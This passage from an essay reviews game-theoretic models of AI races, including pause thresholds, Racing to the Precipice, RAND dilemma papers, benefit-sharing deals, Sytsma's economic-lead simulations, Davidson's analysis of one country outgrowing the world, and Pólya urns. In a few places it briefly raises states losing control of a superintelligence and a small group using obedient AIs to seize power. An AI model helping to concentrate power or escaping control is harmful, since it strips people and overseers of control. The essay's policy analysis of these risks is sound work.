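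C ≥ [W/(1−s)] · [1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)] · (1−p) − 1

If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if

C ≥ [sW/(1−s)] · [e^((1−s)/σ) − 1] · (1−p) − 1

For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. A government that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race (C = 0) will race, and one that thinks it is ten times as bad as victory is good will pause whatever its rival does. The thresholds produce four "worlds":

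| World | What the states do | Example, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, whatever they expect of each other | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | Equal states, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Advantage of 0.2, C from 1.4 to 3.6 |

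Subversion occurs only if one state is well ahead. With an advantage of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning and little reason to take risks. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. If C is, say, 2, the laggard finds that gain worth the danger, and the more reckless state can then win because the stronger one paused.

When luck matters more, it is easier for both states to pause. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by less.

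### When governments merely believe that the winner takes all

Governments act on their beliefs about W and C. Suppose two equal states both put C at 1.2, and the loser would in fact keep 30 percent of the value of winning, so that W is 0.7. If they know this, each is willing to pause as long as the other does, because C is above the threshold of 0.8. But if both believe that the winner takes everything, the threshold rises to 1.6 and both race.

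Each state still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but racing has added a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and lowered each state's true expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.37. A false belief that the winner takes all can therefore cause a dangerous race.

Like Trump, Vladimir Putin has spoken as if W were close to 1. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite his 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A belief about how far a rival has got can also drive a race. They quote Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to support research on an atomic bomb but later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

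### When is it dangerous to know a rival's position?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the idea that information can make a race more dangerous. In its model, n teams each have a random capability between 0 and μ and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams and plays the same role as W.

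If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s · e to it. But it also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent.

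These are the chances of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give for two teams:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When each team knows just its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, so there is serious danger only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if another team is close behind. A close race between strong teams is then dangerous too, which is why full information is worse than teams knowing just their own capability in the second row. With less enmity, full information can be better, as in the third row.

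In this model, the most capable team wins in all three cases, even when teams cut safety, because the others either cut theirs by the same amount or can't cut it by enough to overtake. Luck decides only which team starts out most capable, and competition only makes the result more dangerous for everyone.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model by letting a weaker state win by luck. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that performance counts for more and luck for less, because states then have more reason to give up safety for performance. If one of two equal states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent when decisiveness is 10, but only to 55 percent when decisiveness is 2.

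This changes the conclusion about information. When both states can see each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, an advantage of 0.1 gives the frontrunner a 65 percent chance of winning. So knowing a rival's position is dangerous when the rivals are hostile and close together and the better performer nearly always wins. If luck plays a larger part, public information is safer than private information, although states would be at least as safe if they didn't even know their own capabilities.

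The paper gives examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, while it had 40 itself. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public, and the Americans were close behind. They gave priority to their own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. The paper has one case for each combination of secret or public capabilities and a large or small gap, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

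Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same pattern, luck will matter most early in the race, and the temptation to cut corners will be greatest near the end.

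A larger gap between leader and laggard doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a technology before they know how to reduce its risks. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu's paper describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. This resembles the Subversion world, in which the state that is behind takes the gamble.

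The danger also increases if the losing state can cause a disaster. In an extension of Emery-Xu's model, both states test the technology and both contribute to the overall risk. If they contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose 45 percent less safety than if only the winner contributed to the risk, unless they were already choosing full safety. Each state's caution protects it less because part of the danger comes from its rival.

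Adding developers also usually makes a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, every extra team increases the danger when teams have public information or none. With private information, more teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more developers shifts spending toward speed.

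The same source describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, which is a reason to prefer openness. This is compatible with the earlier results, because two rivals may be safer if they don't know how close they are, but once they have agreed to slow down, each needs to see whether the other is doing so.

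### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear that the other will race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from the assumption of the race's supporters that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it as well as its enemies. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. The paper concludes that a state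 should prefer mutual restraint even to a race it might win.

Katzke and Futerman's example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the better choice in every case and contradicts the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would be 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres.

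They accept that fear can lead a rational state to race. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it holds back. Suppose it also considers these outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build the system. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, so reliable information about China's plans could reverse the decision.

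Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have worked out where one dilemma turns into the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. The first country to develop it gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating rival wins with a probability x, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

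(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the left side is 1.2. With a cost of 1, both countries accelerate and get 6 each, although each would get 7 if both were careful. With a cost of 2, neither gains by accelerating alone. But if both governments wrongly believe that A is 20, the left side becomes 3.2 and they accelerate anyway.

In RAND's model, a race is always one of the stable outcomes, however great the danger. Both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so a country whose rival is accelerating gains nothing by being careful. In Roussel's paper, the risk depends on the winner's caution. A careful state can then make the world safer by winning, and if C is high enough it should pause even when its rival races. Whether states need to trust each other therefore depends partly on whether one careful developer can reduce the danger alone. The 2013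 model and its extensions suggest that it can do so only if the loser doesn't go on to build a dangerous system.

Cooperation also becomes harder as the breakthrough gets closer. In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues include the benefits countries get from AI before the breakthrough. With the numbers above and a cost of 1, if the breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of coming in any given round, careful development has to bring only about 0.02 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 90 percent, careful development has to bring 1.8 more.

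*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a model of a single decision, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable, but existential risks that accumulate over time can make cooperation possible.

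Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the technology safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If researchers made progress at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of a safe system would be 18 percent after one year and 63 percent after five. The main model assumes both players learn at the same rate. If one instead invests more in safety, its AI will be less dangerous than the other's, which gives it a reason to try to win for everybody's sake, though that reason may sometimes be an excuse.

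These models don't show which dilemma is the true one. In Roussel's example, two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma or something like it if C is below 1.6, and in a trust dilemma if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Katzke and Futerman are right if leaders agree with them about the danger. But if one government puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 5, the first races whatever the second does, and the second races because the first does.

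### Sharing the prize before anyone has won

Uncertainty about who will win also gives developers a reason to agree to share the gains. Suppose two equally matched developers compete for a prize of size 1, and each values a share x of it at √x, so the first half is worth more than the second. Each would value a guaranteed half at 0.71 and an even chance of the whole prize at 0.50, so both are better off agreeing to share. A frontrunner would refuse an equal split only if its chance of winning were above 71 percent.

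The shares needn't be equal. If the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning, as in the contest function with an advantage of 0.1 and σ at 0.1, it should accept any share above 53 percent of the prize, and its rival should accept any share above 7 percent. The three developers at the beginning, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, would need at least 25, 9 and 4 percent. Those minimums add up to 38 percent, so the developers could divide the other 62 percent in any way and all be better off than in a race.

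An agreement of this kind could also make the race safer. If the loser gets part of the prize, W is lower and there is less reason to cut corners. If both get half, it no longer matters to them who wins, although they may have less reason to pay for the research.

With linear utility, sharing offers no gain over an even chance of winning everything, because an assured half is also worth 0.50. A frontrunner therefore refuses an equal split as soon as its chance of winning is above 50 percent. Half may be worth even less to someone who mainly wants to be in charge. If a share x is worth x², half the prize is worth 0.25 and an even chance of all of it is still worth 0.50, so this person would rather race.

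Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the gains from a well-managed transition could be so large that leaders would care more about achieving them than about getting a slightly bigger share. This seems plausible for wealth, since a shareholder would be enormously rich in either case. It is less convincing for power, because a government may think its safety depends on being stronger than its rival, and only one of them can be stronger.

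A deal to share the prize becomes harder to reach as the winner becomes clearer. A frontrunner with a 99 percent chance of winning would want about 99 percent of the prize, and a developer that has already won has nothing to gain by sharing. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that developers should agree early to share the benefits, while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that even the current leaders can't be sure their resources will keep them in front, and claims that every participant should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. That stronger claim depends on a high chance of catastrophe, since uncertainty about the winner doesn't by itself reduce the total prize.

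In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues applied the idea to companies by proposing the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a developer would promise to give away part of any profits above an extremely high level, such as 1 percent of the world's output, for the general good. A company that sees only a one in a thousand chance of such profits expects to give up very little by signing, but if it does win, it could give away enormous amounts.

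However, the winner might break its promise. Suppose one of two equal developers would honour an equal split but isn't sure that its rival would. With square-root utility, the agreement is worth making if the developer thinks its rival is at least 41 percent likely to pay. That threshold is encouraging if courts can enforce the contract. But if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, no court can enforce it, and the promise depends on the winner's goodwill. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that valuable agreements fail when one party can't commit credibly, though they hope AI will eventually make treaties easier to verify and enforce.

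A more reliable arrangement would give the others some power before the race ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested merging projects, which is also the second endgame that Altman reportedly described to his staff. Partners in a merged project would already have access to the system, so they wouldn't have to wait for a winner to pay them. They would still have to prevent a small group inside the project from taking it over.

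## Economic simulations of whether an early lead grows or fades

Models of a race stop when somebody wins, and the modeller chooses how much the winner gains. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, simulates what might happen after one side gets ahead. He compares two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of allies. He asks whether an early lead in AI would fade or reinforce itself until the follower could no longer restore the balance. He calls a self-reinforcing lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage, and it doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anybody. The simulation assumes that AI can do any work that people can do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and that it reliably does what its owners want.

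### Four gaps and the equations that link them

The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how good the two sides' AI and production methods are. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much work AI adds to each economy. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and electricity, and the capital gap, Δκ, covers everything else an economy builds, such as factories and roads. Sytsma measures every gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the other side, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares this ratio, so a leader that was twice as good becomes 4 times as good, then 16 times, then 256 times.

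Once the initial head start is over, three equations govern the gaps:

dΔx/dt = λx · Δx + β · min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = λz · Δz + ρ · Δx − τ · max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = λh · Δh + μ · Δy

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying, hiring or building, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. μ is the rate at which higher income turns into new hardware. The term with τ slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh because only AI that is running produces experience.

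The income gap is

Δy = α · Δκ + (1 − α) · (Δx + Δz)

with α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. Suppose the leader is 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment. If investors respond to higher productivity at once, its income is 2.25 times the follower's. If capital builds up slowly, the leader starts at about 1.8 times the follower's income and gets to 2.25 later. Slow capital therefore delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it can't stop the gap from opening.

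### When the gap widens

As long as hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, the gap widens if

β · ρ > λx · λz

The left side is what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI leads to wider use. The right side combines the rates at which the follower catches up in technology and in deployment.

In Sytsma's illustrative "scaling wall" case, the follower catches up quickly (λx and λz are both −0.25) and the loop is weak (β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1). Because βρ is 0.005 and λxλz is 0.0625, the gap closes, eventually halving about every four years. In the flywheel case, λx and λz are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04. The gap widens, even though the follower would halve a technology gap in three and a half years without the loop.

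With unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gap in the flywheel case would double every year. In practice, the leader soon wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. Growth then depends on a reinvestment loop, in which higher income pays for hardware, more hardware allows wider use, wider use improves the AI and better AI raises income. With fast capital, this loop widens the gap if

β · μ > λx · (λh + μ)

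In the flywheel case, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gap still widens, but doubling takes about four and a half years instead of one.

This result needs a lot of investment. Sytsma chose his range for μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. The low end is close to world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and the high end, which the flywheel case uses, is a wartime mobilisation. With everything else unchanged, the gap would close if μ were below about 0.036, or 3.6 percent of GDP.

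### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the simulation 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. During that time the leader gained up to 1 logarithmic unit a year in technology, deployment and hardware, and afterwards the advantage faded. Half of the runs had fast capital and half had slow capital. These are the shares of runs with each result, with fast capital before the slash and slow capital after it:

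| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold in year 20 | Income gap reaches 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

To open a hundredfold gap in output over 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spends a tenth of its income on hardware, that is ten times the follower's entire output.

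In the middle column's runs, by contrast, the leader's income in year 20 is on average only 1.3 times its rival's, so a leader can have a "decisive economic advantage" in Sytsma's sense while being 30 percent richer. Two decades would be a long time for governments not to respond to such a small gap.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx, which Sytsma describes as an intelligence explosion. The reinvestment loop produced 80 of the others. The development flywheel alone produced only 2, because deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

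### How much the ranges decide

The percentages reflect the ranges that Sytsma sampled and are not probabilities that any of this will happen. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive λx makes the gap widen, whatever the other parameters are. His choice of range therefore guaranteed a widening gap in about 62 percent of runs.

Uniform sampling implies that about 2,500 runs had a positive λx and about 1,500 a negative one. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of those with a negative one. If Sytsma had ended the range for λx at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of draws would have been positive, and the overall share with a hundredfold gap would have fallen from 51 percent to 24 percent or less.

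The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a rough calculation. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months, or grows by 1.4 logarithmic units a year. He supposed that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. He also supposed that half of the progress would matter for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals copied its advances. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

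This step has a problem, because the calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, but λx multiplies the existing gap to give that speed. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the lead is smaller, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap widen more slowly than the estimate implies. When the leader's technology is a hundred times as good, the gap widens more than four times as fast as the estimate implies, so the most extreme outcomes are the least reliable.

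The ranges for β and ρ also make a widening gap more likely. Sytsma had no historical evidence for either and drew both from 0 to 1. With these ranges, about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx still satisfy the flywheel condition. Yet more than half of these runs converged, which suggests that scarce hardware was holding the leader back.

An intelligence explosion alone would not be enough to make λx positive, because the leader's AI also has to improve itself faster than the follower copies it. Even if progress began to sustain its own acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues think it doesn't yet do, fast enough leaks of the methods could keep λx negative. The model's firmest result is that a hundredfold gap is likely if technology leads reinforce themselves and unlikely if they don't.

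### What a follower can do late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. In "full-stack denial", it slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely the leader's AI spreads, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets. The policies then stay in place until year 20. This table gives the share of runs in which they prevented a hundredfold gap:

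| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the reinvestment loop because it weakens several links at once. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, the gap would take more than a century to double under strong denial, instead of four and a half years. Against an intelligence explosion, denial mostly provides a short delay. When strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap there, it delays the gap by 1.3 years on average.

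Part of this contrast comes from how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which is too little to make a λx of 0.3 negative. A policy that stopped the leader from training any new models would presumably lower it by much more. The results without an intelligence explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower acts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent. The simulation also assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can impose such policies.

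### What the model leaves out

The two simulated economies don't trade goods or AI services, although real ones might depend on each other for parts or customers. Sytsma thinks trade could either widen or narrow the gap. There are no other countries in the simulation, so a follower can't add allies' hardware to its own. Nobody uses force or loses control of an AI. Including any of these factors could change the result.

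In the model, catching up also gets no easier as the follower falls further behind, even though it would then have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, the gap might eventually stop growing, though it would be very large by then. He tested one other simplification, that AI can replace human workers completely. If some work still requires people, the effect of AI deployment on income changes, but a decisive economic advantage is still possible.

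### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is a less formal analysis that includes trade. Davidson examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He warns that his conclusions are tentative.

If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who then produce more output. Davidson expects growth to speed up as a result, though he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. He illustrates the argument with the equation

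Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. A larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies of 60 and 40 neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger one has grown to 600, the smaller has only reached 100, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 percent.

As with AI capability, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in GDP when growth speeds up. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent a year, a country whose GDP is 50 percent larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If GDP later doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's.

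Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and if the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output first. He thinks AI could lift the United States that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. A similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States over 70 percent. But Britain's share reached only 8 percent, so its rise is weak evidence that a country can get past half. A bloc of the United States and its allies looks more realistic. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already add up to 50.5 percent.

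A country that stopped trading would also lose essential supplies. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that ending trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share and regain its old output after 1.6 doublings, which would take 19 months if output doubled every year or 11 days if it doubled every week. He assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output, but the country that makes the missing machines might lose less. He thinks gradual decoupling is more plausible than a sudden break.

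### Would the technology spread?

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Followers can take apart a robot, train their models on a rival AI's answers or learn from a public demonstration. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A superintelligent American system might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales by its companies.

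He can imagine this happening if the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on chips, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to control the economy. Without such an effort, he expects a lot of the technology to spread.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, repeating his argument that copying would stay at human speed while AI progress accelerated. He added that foreign engineers' copies would be obsolete by the time they were ready. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining a world where only one country has superintelligence, while Davidson was imagining one where others have access to it or to something almost as good.

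Davidson then conceded that if an intelligence explosion is very fast, a six-month lead could be large enough that Germany couldn't catch up using Chinese AI. But he expects software progress to level off eventually, and if the build-up of robots and factories takes many more years, others could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo thinks the build-up would overlap with the software progress, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy by the time the software levelled off. Sytsma's model is closer to Kokotajlo's view, because its catch-up rates are based on historical cases, such as the spread of smartphones, and don't speed up when AI progress does.

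A bloc might also hesitate because it could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson finds this argument unconvincing for a single country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away, or for a bloc with a shared ideology.

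Even a huge lead could end when technology reaches its limits and other countries catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system and keep that share permanently.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world might not control it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but thought that such an extreme economic lead would probably give the country the technology to disable those weapons.

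### Could one company do it?

A company would need to control most of the world's factories and machines as well as its AI. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories double in number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else had at the start. If they double once a year, which was Davidson's original estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it has only $1.7 trillion.

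He later decided that the company would have better technology than this by the time it mattered, because its AI would already have gone through an intelligence explosion. He still thought the company would probably not succeed, because it would have to hold off its own government and might need firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with a rival. But refusing a sale that would help competitors is easier for a company than for a whole country.

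### What luck could change

In Sytsma's runs, the length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap opens. The gap closes in 20 to 24 percent of runs whether the head start lasts three months or two years. The conditions for a widening gap involve the rates of learning, copying and investment, but not the size of the lead. A longer head start does make extreme gaps more common. With fast capital, it raises the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. A longer head start also means a much larger technological lead. If the leader gains 0.5 logarithmic units a year, its technology is 13 percent better after three months and 2.7 times as good after two years.

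If gaps widen, two equal economies are at one of Maxwell's singular points, and early luck matters more than later luck. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, a discovery made four and a half years after another would have to be twice as large to have the same final effect. If gaps close, the effect of early luck fades and recent luck matters more. Sytsma's simulation has no chance discoveries after the start, so it can't show how often a lucky follower would overtake the leader.

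In Davidson's argument, chance matters less when the winner is a country, because one month of good luck can't raise an economy from 25 percent of world output to more than half. Chance could matter more for a bloc. If Canada, with about 2 percent, stayed out of the American bloc, the bloc's share would fall below half, and a close election might decide whether Canada joined. A company would depend on luck far more. If a rival caught up after seven months instead of nine, the company in Davidson's example would have $128 trillion of capital, well short of what it needed, instead of $512 trillion.

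## Experiments and statistics on chance in contests with few winners

In Sytsma's simulation, chance enters only through the starting parameters. The mathematician George Pólya studied a much simpler process in which chance acts at every step and each success makes the next one more likely. In such a process, a few early accidents can decide a contest.

### The Pólya urn

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second ball drawn is also red, the chance rises to 3/4.

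The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with a chance of 1/12, so their total chance is also 1/4. By symmetry, the same goes for one red and for none. However long the drawing continues, every possible number of red balls remains equally likely, so the final share of red could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Yet in any one urn the share of red balls soon settles. Once there are 100 balls, another draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. If 60 of the 100 are red, the final share will be between 50 and 70 percent about 95 percent of the time. A second urn could just as easily settle at 20 percent, but somebody who saw only the first might think that red was naturally the stronger colour. The first draw matters most, and whichever colour it produces ends with the majority three times out of four.

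Even so, one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls in only a fifth of urns. Each draw of a colour makes that colour more likely to come up again, but not by enough for it to take everything, because its chance of coming up only equals its share. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, then after one red draw the chance of another is 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17. In 54 percent of these urns, the colour that comes up first wins every later draw, and in the rest one colour still takes over eventually. If the chance is proportional to the square root, the urn drifts back to half and half.

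### Arthur's competing technologies

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered what would happen if competing firms did better the larger they became. He thought the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, but he had no way to predict which firm that would be. Arthur, an economist, treated the growth of the market as a series of random events. He set out the idea in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

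In the basic model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. One reason is that users benefit from each other. A railway, in an example from the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, gains more from a track gauge if more of the railways it connects with use the same one. For a buyer who prefers A, the two technologies are worth

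A: a + r · n(A)

B: b + r · n(B)

where a is larger than b, r is the benefit from each earlier adopter, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of adopters so far. This buyer will choose B anyway if

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) / r

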